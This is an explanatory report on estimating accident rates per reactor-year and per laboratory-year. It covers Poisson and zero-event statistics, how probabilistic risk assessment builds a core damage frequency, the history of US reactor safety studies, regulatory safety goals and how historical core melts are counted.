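# Estimating the probability of catastrophe per reactor-year and per laboratory-year, and whether frontier AI allows such a rate

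## What a rate per reactor-year or laboratory-year says

Nuclear engineers state the risk of a severe accident as a rate per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Some biosafety analysts state the risk of a dangerous microbe escaping from a laboratory as a rate per laboratory-year. Such rates are useful when accidents are too rare for any single site to have its own record, because analysts can pool experience across sites. If the reactors are alike, a hundred of them running for one year provide as much experience as one running for a hundred years. Whether the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI (the most capable AI models of the day) can be stated in the same way is a newer question, and much of the answer depends on the assumptions behind the older rates.

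A rate per reactor-year or laboratory-year has three parts: a defined event, the number of those events (counted or computed from a model), and a unit of exposure. Changing any of them can change the rate by orders of magnitude even if the hazard stays the same.

### The event and the unit

For a reactor, the event is usually core damage. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this as damage to the nuclear fuel severe enough that the radioactive material it gives off could significantly affect public health if it reached the environment. The material may instead stay inside the containment building. A large early release, which is rarer, is a rapid, unmitigated release from the containment before evacuation and other protective measures have taken effect.

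The same accident record gives a count of five, one or zero, depending on which event is counted. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five reactors that suffered core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Siu and colleagues count one large early release, at Chernobyl. Three Mile Island released very little radioactive material, and although Fukushima released a great deal, by their figures evacuation began about 6 hours into the accident and the earliest release came at about 15 hours. The count is zero if the event is an acute radiation death among the public off site, because they report none at Chernobyl, despite a delay of some ten hours before evacuation.

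Regulators accordingly set different criteria for different events. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) surveyed these criteria for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*. The US objectives are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. The US figure for prompt death is 5 in 10 million per year for an individual living within a mile of the plant's boundary, so it is a rate per person rather than per reactor. The same name can also refer to different events, since some countries call a release "large" if it exceeds a set quantity of radioactive caesium, and others if it would force people to relocate for a long time.

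Laboratory accidents follow a similar sequence. An exposure is a spill, a needle-stick or a torn glove that brings a worker into contact with a pathogen. Some exposures infect the worker, some infections (and some leaks that infect no worker) carry the pathogen into the community, and some of those escapes could grow into a pandemic. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has one exposure every five years, one exposure in 20 infects the worker, one infection in ten spreads outside, and one such escape in ten starts a pandemic. The rate per laboratory-year is then 1 in 5 for exposure, 1 in 100 for infection, 1 in 1,000 for escape by this route and 1 in 10,000 for a pandemic. An "accident rate" quoted for this laboratory without naming the event could be off by a factor of 2,000.

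Most of the figures concern laboratories at the two highest of four biosafety levels, which grade containment. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Staff handle them in ventilated cabinets, in rooms with inward airflow and two sets of doors. Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) is for life-threatening agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, many of which have no licensed vaccine or treatment. Staff there wear full-body suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets. A higher level does not imply a greater pandemic risk. The virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak is a BSL-3 agent, yet it spreads through the air far more readily than Ebola virus does.

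The unit of exposure needs to be defined as carefully as the event. Reactors are easy to count, but Gordon and colleagues report that South Korea calculates the risk of death for each reactor, while the United Kingdom calculates it for the whole site. Laboratories are harder to count. One analyst may count a building with ten separate BSL-3 suites as one laboratory and another may count it as ten, which alone changes the rate tenfold. The amount of work in a laboratory-year also varies, since one suite may house infected animals all year while the suite next door is idle.

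### From a rate to a probability

To turn a rate into the probability of an accident, analysts need a model of how accidents arrive in time. The standard choice is the Poisson model. If λ is the rate and t the exposure, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = (λt)^k · e^(−λt) / k!

With k = 0 this reduces to e^(−λt), the probability of no event, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt).

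According to Siu and colleagues, the model assumes that the process producing accidents stays constant over the period, that an accident in one stretch of time doesn't change the probability of an accident in any other, and that two accidents practically never coincide. Pooling many facilities adds the assumption that they are comparable, or "exchangeable" in statistical terms. Real fleets violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Operators rebuilt equipment and rewrote procedures after Three Mile Island, one tsunami led to three core melts at Fukushima, and risk models of US plants alone give core damage rates that differ more than tenfold. The model is therefore an approximation that works better over a decade than over half a century, and for one class of plant than for all plants worldwide.

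A rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year means that the average wait for an accident at one reactor is 10,000 years, not that the reactor will run that long and then fail. Under the Poisson model, the first accident comes sooner than the average in about 63% of cases, and random events come in clusters with long gaps between them. A long quiet period does not make an accident more likely, and it makes one less likely only if it leads the analyst to lower the estimated rate.

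For a whole fleet the calculation is short. Let p be the probability of an accident at one facility in one year. The facility gets through the year without one with probability 1 − p. If n comparable, independent facilities run for T years, they must get through nT such facility-years, so

P(at least one accident) = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

An accident rate that sounds negligible for one plant can mean a substantial risk for the whole fleet. The world has roughly 440 power reactors, which together accumulate 4,400 reactor-years in a decade. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the probability of at least one accident somewhere in that decade is 1 − 0.9999^4,400, or about 36%, and it would pass one half in about 16 years. At 1 in 100,000, the ten-year probability is about 4%.

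When facilities differ, the analyst adds their separate rates instead of multiplying one rate by n. Siu and colleagues do this for the United States and estimate a rate of roughly 5 in 1,000 per year for core damage anywhere in the country, or about 5% over ten years if nothing changes. Multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years is accurate only when the product is small. For the example of 440 reactors, it would give 44% instead of the correct 36%.

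### When events are few, or have never happened

Dividing five core melts by 15,000 reactor-years gives a rate of 3.3 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with that count, at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. For 440 reactors, those limits give a ten-year probability of another melt between 36% and 99%. The interval accounts only for chance, and it depends on two false assumptions, that all five melts were independent and that the reactors of 1979 resemble those of today.

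The range widens quickly when there are fewer events. The United States has had one core damage accident at a commercial light-water reactor, the common water-cooled type, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, Siu and colleagues calculate a rate of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. The top of that range is 80 times the bottom.

When the count is zero, division gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. The usual remedy is to ask how high the rate could be before an unbroken record became surprising. If each of n trials carries a probability p of the event, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

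(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n trials without the event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to surgeons' reported series of keyhole operations in which no vascular injury had led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They recommend the rule for n above 30, but it is still close at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%.

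The rule shows that a clean record proves little. If ten laboratories work for ten years without an escape, they have 100 laboratory-years of experience, and the upper bound on the escape rate is 3% per laboratory-year. Showing from experience alone that a reactor design's accident rate is below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year would take 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or about 680 years for a fleet of 440 reactors.

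*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how treating an upper bound as a best estimate can mislead. In one of its examples, a dye for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives the new dye an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known rate, only because few people have received it. Comparing bounds with known rates in this way would make any new technology look dangerous next to an old one.

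Their Bayesian alternative starts with a probability distribution for the rate, based on what one believed beforehand (the prior), and updates it with the record. With a prior built around the old dye's rate, the estimate for the new one falls to 0.022%. But after zero events, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The United States has had no large early release in about 3,840 reactor-years, and Siu and colleagues publish three priors for that case. The table compares them with the rule of three; the figures for the second and third priors come from applying the paper's formula.

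| Starting point | Mean estimate, per 100,000 reactor-years | 95% upper limit, per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | none | 78 |
| Prior that treats every order of magnitude from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 as equally likely | 2 | 10 |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an analyst who claims no prior knowledge | 13 | 50 |
| Prior with a mean of 1 in 100,000, a round figure from earlier risk models | 0.9 | 4 |

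With the same record of no accidents, the three priors give mean estimates that differ by a factor of about 14, even though two of the priors are supposed to be neutral. Siu and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration. For a real decision, they want a prior that reflects what engineers know, and Winkler and colleagues reach the same view from medicine. This advice is sound, but following it requires relevant knowledge from somewhere other than the accident record.

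### Three kinds of uncertainty

Chance variation, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty, would remain even if someone knew the rate exactly. A pump that fails to start on average once in a thousand attempts may fail twice this year or not at all. The Poisson formula describes only this kind of uncertainty.

Uncertainty about inputs concerns the pump's failure rate itself. Testing more pumps reduces this uncertainty. Analysts express it as a distribution over the rate, and a single published figure is often the mean of that distribution, which can be well above the median. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an analyst is 90% sure that a plant's core damage rate lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the high values raise the mean to 2.7 in 100,000. The mean is still the right figure for the probability of an accident next year.

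Model uncertainty is doubt about the structure of the calculation. Failures may not arrive at a constant rate, one flood may disable two pumps that the analyst treated as independent, or the list of accident sequences may lack the one that will happen, which is called completeness uncertainty. The ranges printed beside nuclear risk figures typically cover uncertainty in the inputs but not in the model, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge. This omission is serious. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the US regulator's models had missed 30% of the significant precursors (events that went part of the way to an accident) at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

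### Two routes to an estimate

An analyst can estimate an accident rate in two ways. One is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which the analyst lists the failures that could start an accident, estimates how often each occurs and how often the safeguards then fail, and adds up the results. PRA can describe a particular plant as it stands today, and it can cover accidents that have never happened, provided that someone has thought of them. The other way is to divide the number of recorded accidents by the number of reactor-years or laboratory-years. This count includes accidents that nobody foresaw, but it also reflects old designs and past mistakes that may no longer be relevant.

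Siu and colleagues hold that a regulator deciding about a specific plant needs the built estimate because worldwide counts are too coarse. They concede that a large gap between the two should lead the modellers to re-examine their assumptions. Wheatley and colleagues give the record more weight, at least for the overall level of risk, where they think PRA is weakest. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because a built estimate also relies on counts of component failures. Pumps and valves fail often enough to leave a usable record, and they are similar enough across plants for engineers to pool the data.

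## Building a core damage frequency from component failures

To turn records of component failures into a core damage frequency, the analyst must first work out which combinations of failures could melt the core. Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction almost at once, but the radioactive fragments left in the fuel keep producing heat, at first a few percent of full power, and the fuel will melt if nothing carries that heat away. The analyst therefore looks mainly for ways the plant could lose its cooling.

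### Event trees

A PRA begins with a list of initiating events, which disturb normal operation and leave the plant dependent on its safeguards. Examples include a pipe break, a loss of connection to the grid, and a fire in a room full of cables. The list would be too long to work with if analysts treated every pipe separately, so they group events that demand the same response. *Severe Core Damage Frequency and Insights from CANDU 6 Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Santamaura, Nguyen and colleagues) lists 47 groups for the CANDU 6, a Canadian heavy-water reactor, using Wolsong 2, 3 and 4 in South Korea as the reference plant.

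For each group, the analyst draws an event tree. It starts from the initiating event and splits at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure, until every path ends in either a safe core or a damaged one. Lochbaum (2000), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a critique from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reproduces the tree for a small pipe break in a boiling-water reactor. The tree splits first on whether the reactor shuts down, and then on whether a high-pressure system can replace the escaping water. If it can't, the core may still survive, provided that valves lower the pressure far enough for weaker pumps to take over. (Lochbaum calls this diagram a fault tree, a name that most engineers keep for the diagram described in the next part.)

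A single path shows the arithmetic. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years on average. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails 2% of the time. If both fail, the staff have a few hours to get power back from somewhere, and 10% of the time they don't manage it. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage by this path is

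0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.000002 per reactor-year, or 2 in a million.

The other paths end safely. At least one generator nearly always runs, and about 18 times in a million reactor-years both fail but power returns in time. The model therefore implies nine of these near misses for every core damage accident of this type, so an analyst can compare it with operating experience without waiting for a core to melt.

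Each probability in the chain has to reflect what has already gone wrong. A storm that brings down the power lines may also block the roads repair crews need, and an analyst who took the 10% from ordinary power cuts would miss this.

### Fault trees and failure data

To find the 2% for a generator, the analyst works backwards. A fault tree has the unwanted event at the top, here "generator gives no power", and traces its causes downwards until it reaches parts for which failure data exist. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all must occur together. For small probabilities,

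P(A or B) ≈ P(A) + P(B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), if A and B are independent.

In the invented example, each generator might fail to start 0.5% of the time, stop running too soon 0.8% of the time, and be out for repair 0.7% of the time. An OR gate adds these up to 2%. An AND gate then multiplies the probabilities for the two generators, 0.02 × 0.02, which gives 4 in 10,000.

The trees become useful when systems share parts. Suppose both generators draw fuel through one valve, and someone leaves it shut once in 1,000 demands. The valve appears under both generators in the tree, so multiplying the two entries would put the chance of losing both through that valve at 1 in a million, but the correct figure is 1 in 1,000. Software avoids this error by reducing the tree to its minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the top event. The shut valve is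 a cut set on its own, so the software counts its probability only once.

No one could do this by hand for a whole plant. Santamaura and colleagues built fault trees for 25 safety systems and calculated the frequencies of more than 400 accident sequences. With supporting systems such as electricity and cooling water connected, some trees contained more than 2,600 basic failures.

Analysts usually start from the pooled failure rates and use Bayesian updating to add the plant's own record. Siu and colleagues cite a comparison in which modelled reliability agreed reasonably well with experience for four of five safety systems, while data on the fifth were too sparse to tell. They also report that early analysts had to guess how often initiating events occur and guessed too high. Lochbaum gives an example of the opposite error. He argues that the backup system for shutting down General Electric's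 reactors if the control rods fail has proved much less reliable in practice than the risk studies assume.

The failure rate of a single component can strongly affect the estimated core damage frequency. In the CANDU 6 analysis, halving the failure rate of the standby generators cut the estimate by 34%. The team used generic data for diesel generators because reactors of that design had not yet accumulated enough experience.

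### Operators and shared causes

The model includes human error in two places. A technician who leaves a valve in the wrong position after a test has disabled a component before the accident begins, so this error goes into the fault tree with the mechanical failures. Errors during the accident usually go into the event tree. The analyst identifies what the operators must do and how long they have, then assigns a probability that they fail.

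The CANDU 6 study used a simple version of this method because the plant's emergency procedures did not yet exist. It based the probability of operator failure on the time available, counted only errors of diagnosis, and gave no credit for a second attempt. Sequences that included an operator failure contributed about 4 in a million of the total 6.1 in a million. Doubling all the probabilities of operator error after the accident had begun raised the total by 70%, and halving them cut it by 35%. Two-thirds of the result therefore depends on judgements about how people act under stress, for which there are far fewer data than for pump failures.

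Common-cause failure is harder still. Two generators of the same make can share a manufacturing defect, the same crew can service both of them wrongly, or one flood can reach both. The fault tree handles shared parts that the analyst knows about, such as the fuel valve. For the rest, a common method is to estimate the share of a component's failures that would disable its twin as well. Call this share β, and let q be the total failure probability of one generator. Then

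P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q at 2% and β at 5%, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.019², or 0.00036. Their sum is 0.00136, compared with 0.0004 for fully independent generators. Multiplying by 0.05 and 0.10 as before gives about 6.8 in a million per reactor-year. Assuming that one failure in 20 has a shared cause more than triples the estimate, and shared causes account for nearly three-quarters of it.

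Shared causes also change what the plant should do. If failures were independent, a third generator would cut the frequency fiftyfold, to 0.04 in a million. If shared causes disable all three, it would cut the frequency only from 6.8 to 5.0 in a million. A generator of a different make, or one on higher ground, would help more than another copy. But β is hard to measure because several components rarely fail together. With two generators, a β of 1% gives 3 in a million and a β of 10% gives nearly 12.

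Santamaura and colleagues did not include such a calculation but listed it as further work. Their total is probably too low as a result, although their generic diesel data, which they considered pessimistic, raise it.

### The total and its uncertainty

The core damage frequency is the sum over all the paths that end in a damaged core:

CDF = Σ (frequency of initiating event × probability that the safeguards then fail)

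For the CANDU 6, loss of the plant's normal electricity supply accounted for 24% of the total. Failure of both control computers added 17%, loss of cooling to the shields at the ends of the reactor 16%, and loss of the general cooling water 12%. The largest single sequence, at 0.69 in a million, resembles the worked example but requires more failures. The plant loses its normal power, then four separate cooling systems fail, and the operators do not recover any of them in time.

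The total also depends on how long the analyst requires safety systems to run after an accident starts. US studies usually use 24 hours, assuming that operators can stabilise the plant by then. Canadian analysts had often required some cooling systems to run for a month or more. When the CANDU 6 team extended the period for two of the cooling systems, the total for the same reactor rose from 6.1 in a million to 7.7 in a million for one month and 14 in a million for three months. The team did less work on possible repairs for the longer periods, so these figures may be too high.

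To carry uncertainty in the inputs through to the total, the analyst has a computer draw a value from each input's distribution, calculate the total, and repeat this thousands of times. If the two generators have the same unknown failure rate, the computer must use the same draw for both. For example, if that rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the chance that both fail is either 1 or 9 in 10,000, with a mean of 5 in 10,000. Squaring the average rate of 2% gives only 4 in 10,000.

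The mean of the totals exceeds the median because the high values lie much further from the middle than the low ones, and the gap grows with the spread. Analysts often use the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that (natural) logarithm, then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The mean is 1.3 times the median when the top of the 90% range is ten times the bottom, 2.7 times the median when the top is a hundred times the bottom, and about 9 times the median when it is a thousand times the bottom. Two analysts who agree on the median can therefore report means that differ sevenfold if one gives a tenfold range and the other a thousandfold range, so a low mean may reflect an analyst's overconfidence rather than a safe plant.

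Despite this, US regulators compare the mean with their criteria. According to Siu and colleagues, the NRC (the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission) considered using the mean together with a high percentile and chose the mean alone. A practical advantage of the mean is that the means of separate sequences add up to the mean of the total, which is not true of medians.

### From a damaged core to people outside

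Everything so far belongs to a Level 1 PRA, which ends at core damage. In Level 2, analysts start from the damaged core and estimate whether the containment holds, how much radioactive material gets out, and when. Component data help less here because the answers depend on physical questions, such as how molten fuel behaves and how much pressure the building can take, so analysts use physical models as well as event trees.

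Level 3 estimates how the release affects people and land outside the plant, which requires weather data, population maps and assumptions about evacuation. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full PRA of nuclear power plants, covered all three levels and 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. It estimated the frequency per reactor-year at about 1 in 20,000 for a core melt, 1 in 3 million for an accident that promptly killed ten or more people, and 1 in 100 million for one that promptly killed 1,000 or more. On these figures, about one core melt in 150 would promptly kill ten or more people.

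Most studies stop before Level 3. Level 1 and 2 studies are common for operating reactors, but Gordon and colleagues found Level 3 studies in only some countries, including the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Korea. Lochbaum objects that owners call a Level 1 or 2 study a risk assessment even though it estimates only a probability. He is right about the word, and the distinction matters when someone compares a core damage frequency with the risk of a plane crash or a flood, because a core damage frequency does not measure how many people will be hurt.

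### Results since 1975

The first estimates were guesses. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of a catastrophic accident, in which both cooling and containment failed, at around 1 in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

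The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of about 60 people for three years. They gave their accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which for core melt would mean a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. US plants of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt, too few to test this estimate. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a rate as high as 1.5% per reactor-year, 300 times the team's estimate.

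The figure of 1 in 20,000 mainly covers failures that begin inside the plant's own systems. The team considered earthquakes, floods and tornadoes, but Siu and colleagues point out that it gave no numerical estimate of core damage from earthquakes, or from fires and floods inside the plant. The final report dealt only briefly with the serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

The executive summary put the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year, the same as for a meteorite killing that many. In one of its histories, the NRC concedes that the summary presented such low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. Critics attacked the summary, and in 1977 the NRC asked an outside group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

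Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow, though they could not say by how much. They attributed this to sparse data, poor statistics and common-cause failures that had not been quantified. They also doubted the conclusion that accidents started by fires, earthquakes or human error added almost nothing to the risk.

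Some of the faults they found would make the estimate too high. Rasmussen's team had used cautious regulatory assumptions for many uncertain inputs and had given operators no credit for improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done during the fire. The reviewers could not weigh these faults against the others. They also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could not properly check it. According to an NRC summary of the review, Rasmussen's staff had also ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms.

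The industry's defenders disputed the direction of the error but agreed that the error bars were too small. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the 1975 mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low, but judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen also agreed that the uncertainty was understated. The NRC then withdrew its support for the summary. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the NRC as saying that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

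Frank von Hippel, a member of the review group, went further than his colleagues and doubted in a footnote that the method could ever show, with high confidence, that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. His doubt is about the total and doesn't undermine the rest of a PRA. The 1975 team's ranking of the dangers proved useful even though nobody could vouch for the total. The team had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers worried about most. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC had done too little about this finding. Six months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

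NUREG-1150, which the NRC published in final form in 1990, assessed five US reactors individually. An NRC document on its peer review describes it as an update and extension of the 1975 study. The analysts gave uncertainty much more attention this time. They did the earthquake calculation twice, using hazard estimates from a government laboratory and from an industry institute, and reported the two results separately. They also kept internal events, fires and earthquakes apart instead of publishing one distribution for the total. When Siu and colleagues combined these categories, the top of the 90% range was roughly ten or more times the bottom for most of the full-scope studies of that period. According to the NRC, a review committee called NUREG-1150 a good report.

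The most important lesson from these studies was that a plant's main risk can depend on details of its design. Total loss of power might dominate the risk at one plant and a flood or a failed cooling-water intake at another, because of the layout of a room or the number of spare generators. For 61 US units with recent estimates, Siu and colleagues found core damage frequencies from about 4 to 100 in a million per reactor-year, with a mean of about 50 in a million. These estimates include accidents caused by fires, floods, earthquakes and failures within the plant's systems, but only those that begin while the reactor is producing power. The mean matches the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000, but this doesn't show that the earlier estimate was right, because the newer studies cover more hazards and the owners have improved the plants since then.

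Part of the spread comes from differences between analysts. Lochbaum compared 1990s studies of near-identical plants. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share a standard design, yet some events were estimated to be 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. Watts Bar in Tennessee was first rated about 13 times as likely to suffer core damage as its sister plant, Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after some recalculation. Lochbaum was arguing a case, and the NRC has since endorsed a technical standard and a peer-review process for such studies. But his comparison is a fair test of the method as practised at that time, and it suggests that the analyst could matter as much as the plant.

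Claims for new reactors are lower still. Siu and colleagues give a range from 0.04 to 2 in a million per reactor-year for designs current in 2016. Designers can achieve such figures because they run a PRA during design and correct the worst weaknesses. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA* for the UK EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor, describes this use of the method, and the part that presents the core damage results covers internal events. ("PSA", for probabilistic safety assessment, is the usual term for PRA outside the United States.) The improvement is real but limited, because a design refined with the help of a model will naturally score well on that model. If the analysts overlooked accidents with a frequency of 1 in a million, including them would add 2% to a total of 50 in a million, but their frequency would be 25 times the lowest claim for new reactors.

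| Estimate | Core damage, per million reactor-years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | about 50 | Mainly failures in the plant's own systems; no figure for earthquakes, fires or internal floods |
| CANDU 6 at Wolsong | 6.1 | Internal events at full power; no fires, earthquakes or β-type common-cause calculation |
| 61 US units, mostly from 2008 or later | 4 to 100, mean about 50 | Internal events, fires, floods, earthquakes and other external events, during power operation |
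| New designs, as of 2016 | 0.04 to 2 | No breakdown by hazard in Siu and colleagues |

The CANDU 6 figure covers a different event from the others, as well as different hazards. In that design, a separate tank of heavy water, the moderator, surrounds the tubes that hold the fuel and can absorb heat if the main coolant is lost. Santamaura and colleagues count severe core damage only when the moderator is lost too, so their total excludes accidents that damage fuel but leave the tubes intact. The CANDU 6 may well be safer than the average US plant, but the gap between 6.1 and 50 in the table doesn't measure how much safer.

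### Safety goals and how regulators use the estimates

A core damage frequency is useful to a regulator only if there is something to compare it with. In the United States, the comparison goes back to a policy statement of 1986, in which the NRC set two broad goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and their risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

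- For an average individual near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of death from cancer due to all other causes.

The 0.1% is a share of other risks, not a permitted chance of death. The limit for prompt death within a mile of the plant is 5 in 10 million per year, which implies a risk of 5 in 10,000 per year from all other accidents. The *Reactor Safety Study* gave a similar figure, 1 in 1,600, for Americans in 1969. The limit for cancer within ten miles is 2 in a million per year, which implies a background risk of 2 in 1,000. If car travel and medicine became much safer, the same 0.1% would require safer reactors.

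Checking these objectives directly would require a Level 3 study for every plant. The NRC therefore uses simpler measures, substituting core damage for cancer deaths and a large early release for prompt deaths. A plant that just meets the criterion of 1 in 100,000 for a large early release also meets the prompt death objective if such a release would kill no more than 5% of the people within a mile. A plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 meets the cancer objective if core damage would on average give people within ten miles no more than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer. Neither objective covers contaminated land or how many people would have to leave their homes.

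Other countries use the same measures but differ in the values they set and in whether they treat them as limits or objectives. Gordon and colleagues, whose survey draws on more than 20 national organisations, found that many regulators accept a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 for existing plants and want 1 in 100,000 for new ones. Swiss law makes 1 in 10,000 a limit for existing plants, while in the United States and Japan the same number is an objective. The Dutch limit is 1 in a million for all plants, and the regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number. The core damage frequency calculated for the CANDU 6 at Wolsong is one-sixteenth of the US objective but six times the Dutch limit, so whether the reactor passes depends on the regulator as well as on its design.

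In daily practice, US regulators use changes in core damage frequency more than the total. When an owner wants to test a pump less often or keep a generator out of service longer, the analyst runs the same model with and without the change and subtracts. An NRC guide treats an increase below 1 in a million per reactor-year as small. Mexico and Taiwan apply the same criteria, Switzerland sets its threshold ten times lower, and Hungary permits no increase.

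The estimated change in risk is often more reliable than the estimated total. In the worked example, suppose longer maintenance raises the failure probability of one generator from 2% to 2.5%. The estimated risk of core damage by this path then rises from 2.0 to 2.5 in a million in the model with independent failures, and from 6.8 to about 7.3 in a million in the model with shared causes. The totals differ by a factor of three, but the increase is about 0.5 in a million in both models, small enough to pass the US threshold. Subtraction would not remove the discrepancy between the models if the change affected the shared causes themselves, for example if the owner gave both generators to one overworked maintenance crew.

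The NRC also uses PRA models to grade inspection findings and to decide how large a team to send after an incident. It based its 1988 rule on total loss of power directly on PRA results. Officially, the NRC never makes a decision on PRA results alone, because it also considers safety margins, backup layers of protection and compliance with its other rules. Lochbaum objected in 2000 that plant owners were nevertheless using risk studies to cut back on tests and inspections. He said the studies assumed that plants complied with every safety requirement, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. His objection is strongest when a change removes the test that would have revealed a fault in the model's data.

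A core damage frequency for one reactor leaves out accidents that involve several reactors or the pools of used fuel beside them. Regulators have paid more attention to these accidents since Fukushima. "Core damage" also may not describe the accident that matters in new kinds of reactor with very different designs. Gordon and colleagues report that the NRC has recently adopted a licensing approach that applies to any reactor technology and relies on Level 3 measures, which estimate the harm to people outside the plant.

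## Counting core melts against reactor-years of operation

Dividing the number of melted cores by reactor-years of operation is much simpler than building a PRA. Even so, published estimates for the world's power reactors range from about 2 to 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year, mainly because analysts disagree about which melts to count.

### Which melts to count

Almost every list includes the five reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. The rest of the count depends on which kinds of reactor qualify and how much fuel must melt. The table combines lists from several studies and contains 17 reactors. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites a longer list by Cochran and McKinzie of 25 cases of core damage.

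| Kind of reactor | Core damage on published lists | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations, severe damage | Three Mile Island 2 (1979), Chernobyl 4 (1986), Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3 (2011) | 5 |
| Power stations, minor or disputed damage | Chapelcross 2 (1967), Saint-Laurent A-1 (1969), Saint-Laurent A-2 (1980), Greifswald 5 (1989) | 4 |
| Experimental and demonstration reactors | Chalk River (1952), EBR-I (1955), Sodium Reactor Experiment (1959), SL-1 (1961), Fermi 1 (1966), Ågesta (1968), Lucens (1969) | 7 |
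| Weapons production | Windscale (1957) | 1 |

*Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts only the first row. It leaves out experimental reactors because they were small, and weapons reactors because their designers and operators worked under radically different conditions. A simpler reason to leave them out is that the usual totals of reactor-years cover power reactors, so adding Windscale to the count would also require adding the operating years of the world's military reactors to the total.

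Minor melts are harder to classify. A common definition of core damage requires about 1% of the core to melt. At Saint-Laurent in France, the 1969 accident melted 50 kg of fuel out of more than 100 tonnes, and the 1980 accident melted one fuel channel out of more than 1,000. Raju counts both, though they fall below that threshold. He also counts Greifswald in East Germany as a partial meltdown, although Wheatley and colleagues write that 10 to 30 fuel elements overheated there without melting. A list that excludes these three accidents is better for checking a PRA, because a PRA's core damage frequency refers to widespread damage.

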